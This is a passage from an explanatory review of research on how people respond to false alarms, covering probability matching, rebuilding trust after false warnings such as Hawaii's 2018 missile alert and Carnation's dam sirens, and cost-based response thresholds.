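An operator's response rate can also be a poor guide to their speed. An operator who answers every alarm, but always finishes the current job first, has a perfect response rate but a serious delay. Another may ignore three alarms in four and answer the fourth instantly. In an emergency that allows only a few seconds, the first operator's slow response may be no better than none, so a count of responses would overstate how much protection the alarm gives.

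A group's response rate can rise gradually with PPV even if each person switches abruptly from answering no alarms to answering all of them. If 100 operators had thresholds for switching spread evenly between 0 and 1, then at a PPV of 0.25 about 25 of them would answer every alarm and the rest would answer none, so the group would answer about 25% of alarms. Bliss and colleagues partly ruled this out, since only about a tenth of their students answered all or none of the alarms. However, Manzey and colleagues later found that matching in the group average can hide several individual strategies.

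### When people answer far more alarms than are true

The 2005 experiment by Bustamante and Bliss tested a lower reliability than either of the 1995 papers did. The simulated detector had a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of about 5%, but an engine problem had only a 1% chance of arising in any given second. A half-hour session therefore had 18 true alarms and 82 false ones, for a PPV of 0.18.

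If the students had probability matched, they would have answered 18% of the alarms. They answered 54% on average. They responded to 56% of the true alarms and 54% of the false ones, as expected when the two look and sound exactly alike. Overall response rates varied widely among students, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

The scoring helps explain why the students answered so many alarms. They earned three points in total for checking a true alarm and resetting the system, and zero in total for checking a false alarm and cancelling it. They lost three points for ignoring a true alarm and earned one for ignoring a false alarm. A student who always read the engine display correctly would have had the following alarm scores for a session.

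| Policy | Points per 100 alarms |
|---|---|
| Answer every alarm | 54 |
| Answer a random 54% | about 42 |
| Answer a random 18% (matching) | about 33 |
| Ignore every alarm | 28 |

On points alone, the best policy was to answer everything, even though more than four in five alarms were false. The students went only about halfway. They may have held back to protect their performance on the main tasks, which the alarm score left out. When those tasks were easier because an autopilot had taken over the tracking, students answered 51% of alarms, compared with 40% when they had to track by hand. (These two averages include sessions with a second alarm system, which graded its alarms by likelihood and drew fewer responses.)

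In this experiment, "responding" to an alarm meant looking at the engine display, so the 54% measures cross-checking rather than compliance. People are likely to be more willing to look at a gauge than to shut down an engine, which probably explains some of the gap between 54% and 18%.

### Warning sounds for drivers

More recently, researchers have asked whether unreliable warnings help drivers, who can usually see the danger for themselves. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed licensed drivers dashcam clips one to five seconds long. Three short beeps warned of hazards that would have required an immediate reaction, such as a car pulling out.

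In their first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and 46 drivers pressed a key to show whether it was on the left or the right. The beeps started half a second before the hazard, a quarter of a second before, at the same moment, or a tenth of a second after. One clip in five had no beep, and a separate block had no beeps.

Drivers were faster with a beep at any of the four times than with no warning. They located the hazard an average of 77 milliseconds after it began when the beep came half a second early, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beep and the hazard began together. Nobody can react to a sudden event in 77 milliseconds, but road hazards develop gradually, and drivers could often guess where the hazard would appear. Accuracy stayed above 90%, although the earliest beeps lowered it by about three percentage points. Missing beeps did not measurably slow drivers, who were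 about as fast on those clips as in the block with no sounds.

The second experiment introduced false alarms. Another 48 drivers watched clips, half of them safe, and had to decide whether each showed a hazard before saying where it was. In the block with warnings, each driver heard 100 beeps, of which 80 were true for one group and 50 for the other.

Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them. In Song and Wolfe's Bayesian analysis, the reaction times were about 12 times as likely if the beeps made no difference as if they made one.

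Ignoring the beeps was reasonable for the group with 50% true alarms. Half of all clips contained a hazard, so a beep that was right half the time carried no information. The alarm in Manzey's chemical plant was more useful even with a PPV of 0.10, because it doubled the odds of a fault. The result for the 80% group is more surprising, because a beep raised the odds of a hazard from 1:1 to 4:1. If drivers matched probabilities, this group should have used the beeps more than the 50% group did.

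The drivers still heard the sounds, since after a safe clip they were quicker to report no hazard if there had been a false beep. They may have had little to gain from true beeps, because they already located about 93% of hazards correctly. Distracted or tired drivers on a real road might benefit more.

A warning is also harder to ignore when it indicates a location. Song and Wolfe describe an earlier experiment in which a visual cue marked the location of the hazard but was right only half the time. Drivers found the hazard faster when the cue was right, but their accuracy fell drastically when it was wrong. A false beep is less harmful because it doesn't make the driver look at the wrong side of the road.

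Song and Wolfe consider false alarms a likely reason why the benefit disappeared, but they acknowledge that their second experiment also halved the share of clips with a hazard. Participants also had to decide whether there was a hazard at all, which probably explains much of the rise in average reaction time with a well-timed beep, from 0.28 seconds to 1.67 seconds. A cleaner test would keep half the clips free of hazards and compare beeps that never sound in those clips with beeps that sometimes do.

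In some other simulator studies, drivers complied less with collision warnings that were often false. In others, drivers braked sooner with an imperfect warning than with none, even when more than 20% of the alarms were false. Song and Wolfe note that several of the more favourable studies had eight or fewer false alarms in a session, whereas every driver in their second experiment heard at least 20. They suggest that people may tolerate a certain *number* of false alarms and then stop using the system.

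That rule would differ from matching. Someone who matches should respond to nearly all alarms from a system with 20 false alarms in 1,000, but to only half the alarms from a system with 20 in 40. Someone with a fixed limit of fewer than 20 false alarms would stop responding to both. The second experiment can't distinguish between these rules because both groups heard 100 beeps, so the group that heard more false alarms also heard a higher proportion of them, and even the more reliable system may have exceeded the limit.

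## Restoring trust in a warning after false alarms, from 1984 on

Song and Wolfe suggest that drivers might stop using a warning system after a certain number of false alarms. If people do this, they may not return to the system even if it later becomes accurate. If they instead respond in proportion to the system's record, each true alarm should restore some of the trust lost to a false one.

After a false alarm, the people who run a warning system can wait for a true alarm to restore trust, explain what went wrong, announce that the system has improved, or make the next alarm more urgent. Only a true alarm proves that the system can detect the danger. Explanations and announcements work only if listeners believe a source they have begun to doubt, and a more urgent alarm may get attention without changing anyone's beliefs.

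### How many true alarms make up for a false one

Simple arithmetic gives a benchmark. Suppose a listener keeps an exact count and believes that a share *r* of a source's past warnings came true. After one more false alarm, the number of true alarms needed to bring the share back to *r* is

*r* / (1 − *r*)

One true alarm therefore offsets one false alarm only when the source has been right half the time. A source that has been right 80% of the time needs four true alarms to offset a false one, and a source that has been right 95% of the time needs 19. At 25%, one true alarm offsets three false ones. A false alarm also lowers a short record more than a long one. It reduces a record of 4 out of 5 from 80% to 67%, but a record of 80 out of 100 only to 79%.

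People who don't keep count of past alarms may regain trust faster than this if they react only to the most recent one. They may not regain it at all if they have stopped paying attention to the alarms.

Research on automation suggests that trust usually returns gradually. John Lee and Neville Moray (1992), in *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*, had people run a simulated juice-pasteurising plant in which a pump sometimes developed a fault. Operators' trust fell after a fault and recovered over several later trials. But they were rating equipment that did a job for them, not a warning system, and they could see a pump work properly far more often than residents can see a disaster warning come true.

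Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc's *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012) reported less recovery of trust. Participants used forecasts of overnight temperatures to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Early forecast errors reduced their trust, and later accuracy did not restore it. This could mean that people give extra weight to first impressions, but someone who weighed every forecast equally would also trust the forecasts less for a while after early errors. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare people who see the same number of errors in different orders.

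In Bolton and Katok's *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018), students chose in each of 100 rounds of a game whether to pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The cost was 75 tokens for some students and 25 for others. Some received only advice to pay or to take the risk, some saw only the probability of a loss, and some got both. Everyone saw whether the loss would have occurred, so even students who paid could find out whether the forecast had been right.

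When protection cost 75 tokens, paying was worthwhile on average only if the chance of a loss was above 75%, so advice to pay was an uncommon and fairly reliable warning. If the probabilities of a loss were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which fits the averages in the paper, about 88% of these warnings would have been true. Students who received only advice followed just 62% of them.

Bolton and Katok estimated how past errors affected students' willingness to follow a forecast that called for departing from the usual best choice. Their estimates imply the following changes in the odds that a student would follow the next such forecast.

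| Forecast format | Each past wrong forecast | Each further round played | Right forecasts needed to offset a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | −9% | +2.5% | about 2.8 |
| Probability, with or without advice | −5% | +2.5% | about 1.2 |

The last column treats the gain from each round as the effect of a right forecast. On the same assumption about the probabilities, about 69% of forecasts were right, so a student who kept an exact count would have needed 2.2 right forecasts to offset each wrong one. Students who got only advice needed slightly more than that, and students who saw probabilities needed fewer.

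These ratios are rough because Bolton and Katok's model counted rounds played rather than hits, so some of the gain may have come from students learning how to play. Across all the forecast conditions, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and students' willingness to follow the forecasts hardly changed over the 100 rounds.

In the model, every wrong forecast also counted as a "false alarm", including losses that followed advice to take the risk. With the expensive protection, a student could expect 31 wrong forecasts in 100 rounds, of which about 28 would be missed events and only about 3 would be false alarms in the ordinary sense. With the cheap protection, most errors were ordinary false alarms, but the forecasts that called for a change of behaviour were all-clears. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how errors damage a forecaster's general credibility than about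 whether one hit makes up for one false alarm.

Combining false alarms and misses may also hide opposite effects. Nautilus describes an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues in which people spent points on protection over ten simulated seasons. Compared with people who had more accurate forecasts, those whose forecasts were prone to false alarms bought less protection, while those whose forecasts were prone to missing extreme seasons bought more. The latter group did so whether or not there was a warning, because they had stopped trusting forecasts of a safe season.

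### Explaining why an alarm was false

Explaining a false alarm can help restore trust if it persuades people not to count that alarm when they judge the system's reliability. Suppose 8 of a system's 10 alarms have been true and the next is false because a technician pressed the wrong button. If residents are sure this can't happen again, they still have reason to expect 80% of alarms to be true. If they think it could happen again, the figure falls to 73% (8 of 11).

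A chapter of Breznitz's 1984 book describes attempts to restore credibility in this way. After cancelling a threat of shock, the experimenter told participants why, giving information that had not been available when the threat was made. This did not restore credibility.

Participants couldn't check the explanation, which came from the same people who had made the threat. They had also already been afraid for nothing, and a good reason for the cancellation couldn't undo that. Residents who hear that a storm turned out to sea, however, can check its path themselves, which may be why the advice for public agencies is more optimistic than Breznitz's result. *False Alarms and Near Misses* recommends that agencies always explain false alarms, as a way to make people more willing to accept repeated ones.

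Agencies can also explain that a warning was reasonable even though the danger did not arrive. The same briefing note compares a well-constructed warning to fire insurance, which is not a mistake just because the house never burns. This reasoning is sound for a single warning, but people who hear warnings may have no way to tell a reasonable precaution from a bad forecast, whereas homeowners can compare insurance prices with how often houses burn.

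Bolton and Katok tested a related kind of explanation in a second study, using only the more expensive protection. All students read in the instructions that following the advice would earn the most money on average, but that the advice could turn out wrong in any particular round. One group also learned the exact rule behind the advice, which was to pay for protection whenever the expected loss was greater than the cost.

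Students who had read the explanation of the method followed the advice about as often as those who hadn't. Adding the probability of a loss clearly changed how often students heeded warnings, whether or not they had read the explanation. With only 29 students in each of the two advice-only groups, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the explanation. Students also read the explanation before any errors occurred, so they could have forgotten it by the time the advice was wrong. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people will forgive errors once they understand how a forecaster makes decisions.

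Explaining an error can do harm by reminding people of it. In a 2020 experiment by Rafkin and colleagues, all participants read statements in which Donald Trump acknowledged the danger of the coronavirus. Those who had first read examples of Trump playing it down saw the government as less credible than those who had first read neutral statements. The earlier messages were reassurances, not false alarms, but an agency that explains a false alarm also has to bring up its own inconsistency.

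### Announcing a better system or sounding a more urgent alarm

James Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) compared two quicker methods in *Reversal of the Cry-Wolf Effect*. They divided 60 students into three groups of 20. They told one group that false alarms were rarer than they were, gave another more urgent alarms, and used the third as a control. Both methods increased the students' responses to alarms.

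The result shows that a poor record doesn't permanently determine how people respond. But the alarms had not become more accurate, so the extra responses were not necessarily an improvement. Suppose 25% of alarms are true and operators can't tell them from the false ones. If operators go from answering 25 alarms in 100 to answering 50, they will catch about 6 more real problems and respond to about 19 more false alarms. This is worthwhile only if ignoring a real problem does more than three times as much harm as responding to a false alarm.

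False reassurance should also wear off as people hear more alarms. Suppose a listener is told that 75% of alarms are true and gives that claim as much weight as 20 alarms experienced personally. If only 25% are true, the listener's estimate should fall to about 50% after 20 alarms and 33% after 100. An operator who hears dozens of alarms in a shift would quickly find out that the claim was wrong, while a resident who hears one siren a year might believe it for decades.

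An exaggerated claim also makes trust harder to restore after later errors, because a source with a better reputation needs more true alarms to make up for each false one. Later experiments on truthful disclosure avoid this problem because participants receive an accurate figure, which their experience will confirm.

Breznitz found that a cancelled threat reduced fear more when the next threat closely resembled it. People might therefore distrust a new alarm less if its sound or name differs from the old one's, even if the town has kept the same faulty detector.

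More urgent signals have a similar weakness. If designers make every alarm more urgent, people can't use urgency to tell which alarms are true. In earlier experiments, urgency affected responses only modestly, and reliability mattered more. Urgent language can also damage trust when the warning turns out to be wrong, since Breznitz found a larger false alarm effect when the cancelled threat had seemed more probable.

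Forecasters sometimes try to address distrust directly. Before Hurricane Sandy reached the north-eastern United States in October 2012, the National Weather Service issued a strongly worded warning that urged people who thought the forecasts were exaggerated to err on the side of caution. *False Alarms and Near Misses* presents this as a response to public scepticism. Nobody compared the wording with an ordinary warning, so the storm's death toll of 285 people in seven countries cannot show whether it persuaded anyone.

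### The Hawaii missile alert of 2018

In *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, Murthy, Krishna and colleagues trace Hawaii's false missile alert of 13 January 2018 to a preparedness drill held during a shift change. An employee of the state's emergency agency thought the threat was real and sent the alert. The agency didn't require a second person to approve it, and its plans for the drill had no procedure for sending an all-clear.

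Explaining the false alert to the public could have either raised or lowered trust in later alerts. Residents learned that a misunderstanding at the agency had caused it, not a faulty missile detector. But they also learned that one confused employee could alarm the whole state, which was a good reason to doubt the next alert until the agency changed its procedures.

Murthy and colleagues analysed 14,530 original tweets from the 38 minutes before the official correction and the 38 minutes after it. In the first period, people tried to understand the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was real, and expressed fear. Mistrust of the authorities appeared as a theme only in the second period, along with complaints about the slow correction and about not knowing how to take shelter. One person asked how anybody could trust another missile alert after this mistake.

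The tweets record how people felt within an hour of the correction, so they don't show what those people would do months later. The search also selected tweets by their wording, so it could include people far from Hawaii. Most people could hardly have blamed the agency for a false alarm before they knew it was false.

In *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) surveyed people about what they did during the alert and how they felt afterwards. According to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, most respondents did not take shelter immediately but looked for more information, for example by checking the news and watching what other people did. Some later said they didn't trust their local government to handle future emergencies, while others, Nautilus reported, planned to be better prepared.

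Respondents also said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. This fits Breznitz's finding that a false alarm does the most damage to trust in warnings about similar threats, but respondents may have trusted tsunami warnings more to begin with. DeYoung and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and email, so their survey can show that reactions varied but not how common each one was in Hawaii.

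Experience before the alert may have mattered too. April Guillory, who hid in a laundry room with her family, told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that she would believe a similar message again. The family had trained for such situations while stationed in Japan and South Korea. Guillory accepted that the agency's staff had made a human mistake and expected them to do better. Major and Atwood studied a failed earthquake prediction in *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, and found that some people rated the messages about it as more credible than before, while others rated them as less credible.

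DeYoung recommended sending future warnings through more channels, because people wanted several signs that a warning was real. But extra channels help only if they don't all repeat the same mistake. The Hawaii alert had already gone out on phones, television and radio, and it was wrong on all of them because one employee had triggered it. The air-raid sirens, which that employee's message had not set off, stayed silent, and this gave some residents a better clue.

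### The dam sirens in Carnation

Officials in Carnation, Washington, had several chances to restore trust in the dam sirens, but more false alarms followed each time. In July 2020, a crew working on the warning system accidentally set off the first. Residents could reasonably have treated a single false alarm as a one-off, but by August 2023 there had been six, and Carnation declared a state of emergency to press Seattle, which owns the dam, to fix the problem.

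At a public meeting that September, the head of Seattle's water utility, Andrew Lee, admitted that it had failed the town and promised a new system in October. The new siren was too quiet. A resident across the street found it much harder to hear and understand than the old one. The utility then upgraded the sirens, but an eighth false alarm followed in late March.

After that, residents had good reason to doubt any further promise that the problem was fixed. The mayor was already finding the evacuation site empty, and the false alarms had made a prompt evacuation of the town less likely. But Kira Avery, the director of the town's senior centre, said that its staff understood better how to evacuate because of the alarms.

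In Carnation, a true alarm can't realistically restore trust in the siren, because the dam would have to fail. The weekly test shows whether people can hear the siren, but not whether they should believe it. A long period without false alarms would leave the share of true alarms at zero out of eight. That share also reveals little about whether the system would detect a collapsing dam, because all eight activations were accidental.

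The utility planned to add indoor alarms, evacuation signs and highway messages. These could help residents who now wait for confirmation get it sooner. But if the same fault can set off the siren, the indoor alarms and the highway messages, residents will have more alarms without a better way to tell whether the dam has failed.

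## The costs and payoffs of responding, from the 1980s to the 2010s

A resident who ignores a siren may have stopped believing it, or may think the danger could well be real but decide that leaving home isn't worth the trouble. The decision depends partly on how much trouble it is to respond and how much the resident would lose by ignoring a real danger. Someone who weighs these consistently will respond to every alarm whose chance of being true is above their response threshold and to none below it, rather than matching probabilities.

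### Deriving the response threshold

Suppose that responding to an alarm costs *C* and fully prevents a loss *L*, and that the alarm has a probability *p* of being true. Responding costs *C* whether or not there is danger. Ignoring the alarm costs nothing if it is false and *L* if it is true, which averages out at *pL*. Responding is therefore cheaper when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*

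If responding costs 5 (*C*) and ignoring a real danger costs 100 (*L*), the threshold is 0.05, so it is worth responding to an alarm that is true one time in ten. Over 100 such alarms, responding every time costs 500, while ignoring them all costs 1,000 because ten of the dangers are real. Someone who matches probabilities by responding to ten alarms at random incurs an average cost of 950, with 50 for the responses and 900 for the nine real dangers they ignore, which is only slightly better than having no alarm at all.

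Mixed policies like this one never beat both answering every alarm and answering none. A person who answers a random share *q* of alarms has an average cost per alarm of *qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*. This cost changes linearly with *q*, so it is lowest at *q* = 0 or *q* = 1, unless *p* is exactly at the threshold, where all policies have the same cost.

Meteorologists have long used this calculation to estimate what a forecast is worth, and Bolton and Katok built their forecasting game on it. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied it to Aesop's fable. They supposed that six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to the hillside, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. Responding costs $60 and ignoring a wolf costs $600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of one is above 10%. Up to 90% of his warnings could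 then be false without anyone having made a mistake. In the fable, the villagers gave up after two or three false alarms, so Roulston and Smith suggested that the boy's real error was to overestimate how rational they were.

The simple formula treats a response as equally expensive whether the alarm is true or false. In many jobs it isn't. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, set out a more general rule that Joachim Meyer had derived in 2004, with a separate value for each of the four possible outcomes. Let *K* be how much worse off a person is after responding to a false alarm than after ignoring it, and *M* how much worse off they are after ignoring a true alarm than after responding to it. The threshold then has the same form as in Getty's experiment:

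*K*/(*K* + *M*)

This reduces to *C*/*L* when every response costs *C*, because *K* is then *C* and *M* is *L* − *C*.

In Bustamante and Bliss's engine-alarm experiment, ignoring a true alarm lost six times as many points as checking a false one, so answering was the better choice whenever the chance that an alarm was true exceeded 1/7, or about 14%. Because 18% of the alarms were true, answering all of them earned the most points.

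The threshold for responding is higher when protection only partly works. If a response prevents half the loss, the harmful event has to be twice as likely before responding is worth the same cost. In the example with a cost of 5 and a loss of 100, the threshold would rise from 0.05 to 0.10.

### Operators with evidence of their own

The calculation so far assumes that the alarm is a person's only evidence, but a pilot or plant operator can usually check instruments too. Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed this situation in *Systems with Human Monitors*, covering automated factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms. They treated the operator and the alarm as a single detection system with two detectors, which receive noisy and partly overlapping evidence.

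An operator in this position should accept weaker evidence of danger after an alarm than after silence, because danger is more likely when a reliable alarm sounds and less likely when it is silent. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) gives a modern version of this argument. In the simulated chemical plant described earlier, one condition had a PPV of 0.30 and an NPV of 0.93. An operator there might also see some independent sign of a fault. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the operator should act after an alarm when that sign is more than about 2.3 times as likely with a fault as without one. After silence, it would have to be more than about 13 times as likely.

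An operator who follows this rule will answer some alarms and ignore others, depending on what the instruments show. The overall response rate could be 30% or 60%, and an observer who saw only that rate might mistake the operator's behavior for probability matching. To distinguish this rule from probability matching, a researcher has to either give participants alarms that look identical and no other information, or record what other information they saw.

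Sorkin and Woods also found that the performance of the whole system depends heavily on how well the alarm's setting fits the way the operator monitors. Designers usually choose the setting that gives the alarm alone the best balance of hits and false alarms, but that setting does not give the best results once a person has to act on the alarm. Sorkin and Woods argued that designers could gain a lot by accounting for the operator's workload. An operator who can check only ten events an hour may do better with an alarm that picks out the ten most suspicious than with one that flags forty.

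Roulston and Smith analyzed a similar problem for weather warnings. They assumed that fewer people comply when forecasters warn at lower probabilities. In their simplest version, the share of people who comply equals the lowest probability at which the forecaster warns, and forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If protection costs very little compared with the loss it prevents, *C*/*L* is close to zero, and a fully rational public would want a warning at the slightest risk. But in this model almost nobody would comply with such warnings, so the forecaster prevents the most damage by waiting until the probability reaches about 58%. The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

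Roulston and Smith acknowledged that how false alarms affect compliance was poorly understood. In their simplest model, people act on warnings less often than they would if their response rate matched the share of warnings that came true. With a 58% warning threshold, about 79% of warnings would come true, but only 58% of people would act on them. In a more realistic version, where confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduced average costs by less than 5%.

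### Why better operators get worse warnings

Meyer continued this line of analysis in 2001, when he proposed compliance and reliance as two dimensions of trust in a warning system. In 2004 he divided the influences on people's responses into three groups. Normative factors are the probabilities and payoffs that determine the best response, and the other two groups concern the task and the operator.

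Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, pointed out that skilled operators prevent many of the problems a warning system is meant to detect. Real problems become rarer, so a larger share of the warnings these operators receive is false. They demonstrated the effect in an experiment with a process control task.

Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. If a careless operator lets the process drift into danger in 10% of periods, 67% of the warnings will be true. If a careful operator lets it drift in only 1% of periods, only 15% of the same detector's warnings will be true. With a response threshold of 0.25, the careless operator should answer every warning, and the careful one should answer none unless the instruments also indicate danger. A manager who compared only their response rates might wrongly conclude that the careful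 operator was complacent.

### Do people respond to changes in the payoffs?

Botzer and colleagues tested whether people take payoffs into account when they set an alarm themselves. They had 72 engineering students run a simulated quality control task in which a red or green cue was the only information about each product. The students chose how much evidence of a fault would turn the cue red, and could adjust this setting after every ten products. In some batches, they lost 120 points for approving a faulty product and 50 for discarding a good one. In others, the penalties were reversed. Faults were either rare (15% of products) or common (85%).

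The students made the alarm more sensitive when misses carried larger penalties, but moved the setting only about a quarter as far as they should have. They adjusted better to the frequency of faults, moving a little over half as far as they should have. Students who could see the PPV and NPV that each setting would produce came close to the best adjustment for the frequency of faults, but still reacted too little to the penalties. Their settings looked most like those of someone trying to be right as often as possible, regardless of the penalties. Researchers who study signal detection have often found adjustments that are too small, a pattern they call "sluggish beta".

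Once the students had set the alarm, though, they followed its cue on 90–95% of products, so they came much closer to extreme responding than Bliss's students did. Given the payoffs, the best policy was to follow the cue every time, but the students complied with red cues somewhat less when faults were rare.

An earlier experiment, *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (2001), found a similar pattern when cue reliability changed. Participants saw a green or red cue before a display of numbers. They tended to rely only on highly valid cues, which fits a threshold better than a gradual decline in reliance. But having cues at all, even poor ones, changed how willing they were to take risks.

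*Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) tested the threshold more directly. Its 207 participants each had $25 and could lose $20 if a computer drew a black ball. Protection cost $5, so someone who cared only about average earnings should have bought it whenever the risk was above 25%. In the first task, participants knew the exact risk and received no warning. Only 13% bought protection at a 10% risk, but 70% did at a 30% risk.

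If everyone had matched, protection would have risen only from 10% to 30% of participants. About 70% behaved as if they had a single threshold, in that they never bought protection at one risk and then declined it at a higher one. But their thresholds differed, and 29% of participants started buying at risks of 15% or less, which makes sense for people who especially dislike large losses. The gradual rise in the group average therefore came largely from individuals who switched at different points.

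This is good evidence that people can use a threshold, but the task made it easy. Participants saw each risk only once, in rising order, and got no feedback. Matching is a pattern in how people respond to a series of similar alarms, so someone who chose consistently in this task might still have matched across 50 identical alarms.

### Workload and the price of checking an alarm

People give up more by responding to an alarm when their main task is demanding. Bliss and Dunn studied workload in 2000, and Manzey and colleagues list that work among the experiments in which frequent false alarms led people to respond slowly or ignore alarms. But a slow response can be the right choice, as in Getty's experiment.

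In Bustamante and Bliss's experiment, workload could easily reverse the best policy. Answering an alarm earned an average of only 0.26 points more than ignoring it. If a student valued the tracking performance lost by turning away from the main screen at more than 0.26 points, the student should have ignored every alarm. Students answered modestly fewer alarms when they had to track by hand, which is the direction the threshold rule predicts. But without knowing how much each student valued good tracking, we can't tell whether they answered too few alarms or too many.

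People who can check an alarm before acting have a third option. If a check costs *k* and always reveals the truth, it is the best choice when *k* is less than both *pM*, the average cost of ignoring the alarm, and (1 − *p*)*K*, the average cost of acting on it immediately. Checking is therefore worthwhile in a middle range of probabilities,

*k*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *k*/*K*

People should ignore the alarm below this range and act without checking above it. The range narrows as the checking cost *k* increases, and it disappears when *k* reaches *KM*/(*K* + *M*).

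Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, studied this choice with 72 students in Israel. Each student saw a blurry picture of nine digits for one second and had to decide whether it contained a 3, with help from a cue that was sometimes wrong. They earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 10 for a wrong one. They could give up 2 points to look at the picture for another three seconds.

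The students worked with one of three systems:

| System | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Equal numbers of both errors | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Prone to misses | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Wiczorek and Meyer varied the perceived risk by changing the story they told students. Half were told that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the other half that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The scoring was the same in both versions. A wrong answer left a student 20 points worse off than a right one, so a conclusive second look was worth spending points on whenever the chance of a mistake was above 10%.

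The cancer story nevertheless led students to re-check more often. The increase came almost entirely from those whose system was prone to false alarms. They re-checked more than the other two groups in the cancer version and less in the tissue version. Since even the best cues were wrong 20% of the time, the extra checks probably brought students closer to the best policy, unless their first look had already given them the answer. But the points can't explain the increase, because only the imagined stakes differed between the two versions.

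In the cancer version, false alarms also made students doubt the system's "no target" cues. Students whose system was prone to false alarms often re-checked both its alarms and its "no target" cues, whereas students whose system was prone to misses mainly re-checked the "no target" cues. Several earlier studies without a re-check option had found the same asymmetry.

Even students whose system had equal PPV and NPV re-checked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues. Wiczorek and Meyer thought that people might be unwilling to risk missing something important. Another possible explanation is that one second may be enough to spot a 3 but not to be sure that none of nine blurry digits is a 3. The experiment is modest evidence for either explanation, because it had only about 12 students for each combination of system and story, and Wiczorek and Meyer had not predicted some of the results.

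### Ignoring an alarm without distrusting it

Two people can hold the same belief about an alarm and respond in opposite ways. If both think it has a 30% chance of being true, someone whose threshold for responding is 10% should respond and someone whose threshold is 50% should not. The second person's threshold may be higher because they have further to travel, less to lose or a response that works less well. They can ignore every alarm without having lost trust in the alarms.

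Changes in compliance can be just as misleading. With a threshold of 25%, a person whose estimate falls from 30% to 20% goes from answering every alarm to answering none, although their opinion of the system has hardly changed. Someone whose estimate falls from 90% to 40% keeps answering every alarm despite trusting the system much less.

People also consider the disruption an alarm causes. Before the 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which killed 11 workers, someone had switched off the general safety alarm so that false alarms wouldn't wake people at three in the morning. Ugarov and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the high death toll. Those responsible could have believed that the alarm would sound in a real emergency and still have worried too much about lost sleep, or too little about a rare disaster.

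People's reports about a warning system do not always match their behaviour, either. In an experiment in *Responses to alerts and subjective reports*, participants responded faster and more strongly to more informative alerts, but did not report that these reduced their workload any more than less informative ones did. Asking people a general question about how helpful a system is may therefore miss clear differences in how they respond to it.

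Asking for a probability is more precise. In later tasks, Ugarov and colleagues gave participants a warning or an all-clear about the ball, and asked whether they would pay for protection and how likely they thought the ball was to be black. Participants knew which mistakes each system could make and how often it made them. The table shows averages across several levels of risk.

| Signal | Possible errors in the system | True risk | Average estimate | Bought protection |
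|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-clear | None | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| All-clear | Misses only | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| All-clear | False alarms only | 0% | 21% | 28% |
| All-clear | Both | 11% | 31% | 41% |
| Warning | None | 100% | 86% | 83% |
| Warning | Misses only | 100% | 62% | 86% |
| Warning | False alarms only | 51% | 67% | 81% |
| Warning | Both | 54% | 56% | 88% |

After a warning, the average estimate ranged from 56% to 86%, but the share who bought protection stayed between 81% and 88%. This is roughly what the threshold rule predicts, since all these averages are far above 25%. Someone who saw only the purchases would have concluded that participants trusted the four kinds of warning about equally. After an all-clear, when many people's estimates were probably close to the threshold, purchases rose along with the estimates.

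The estimates also reveal mistakes that can't be seen from the purchases alone. If a system never misses a black ball, an all-clear means the ball is white, however many false alarms the system gives. Yet 28% of participants paid $5 for protection after such an all-clear, and the average estimate of the risk was 21%. Many of those who paid were acting sensibly on a false belief, because the system's false alarms had led them to trust its all-clears less.

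## The 2014 test of whether individuals really match

In Ugarov and colleagues' game, the share of people buying protection rose gradually with the risk, even though most individuals switched to buying it at a single level of risk. Probability matching among alarm operators might likewise appear only in the group average. In 2014, Manzey and colleagues published four experiments, with 256 students in total, that recorded how each person responded to alarms.

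### The task, the training and the payoffs

The students ran the simulated chemical plant described earlier, doing two jobs on one screen. In the ordering task, they subtracted one number from another to calculate how much of a chemical the plant needed, and earned 1.5 points for each correct order. Meanwhile, filled containers passed a control station at about six a minute. An automatic system showed a green light if it judged the container good and a red light as an alarm. Students had five seconds to click a "rework" button or let the container pass.

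Manzey and colleagues randomly assigned each student to one of five groups with different base rates of faults, which gave alarms with PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Students gained two points for a right decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one. Because the penalty was the same for both kinds of mistake, the response threshold was 0.5. On points alone, students should have ignored every alarm at PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3 and answered every alarm at 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.5, their choice made no difference to the expected alarm score, but ignoring alarms left more time for orders. Students received €7 plus a bonus of up to €8 that depended on their points.

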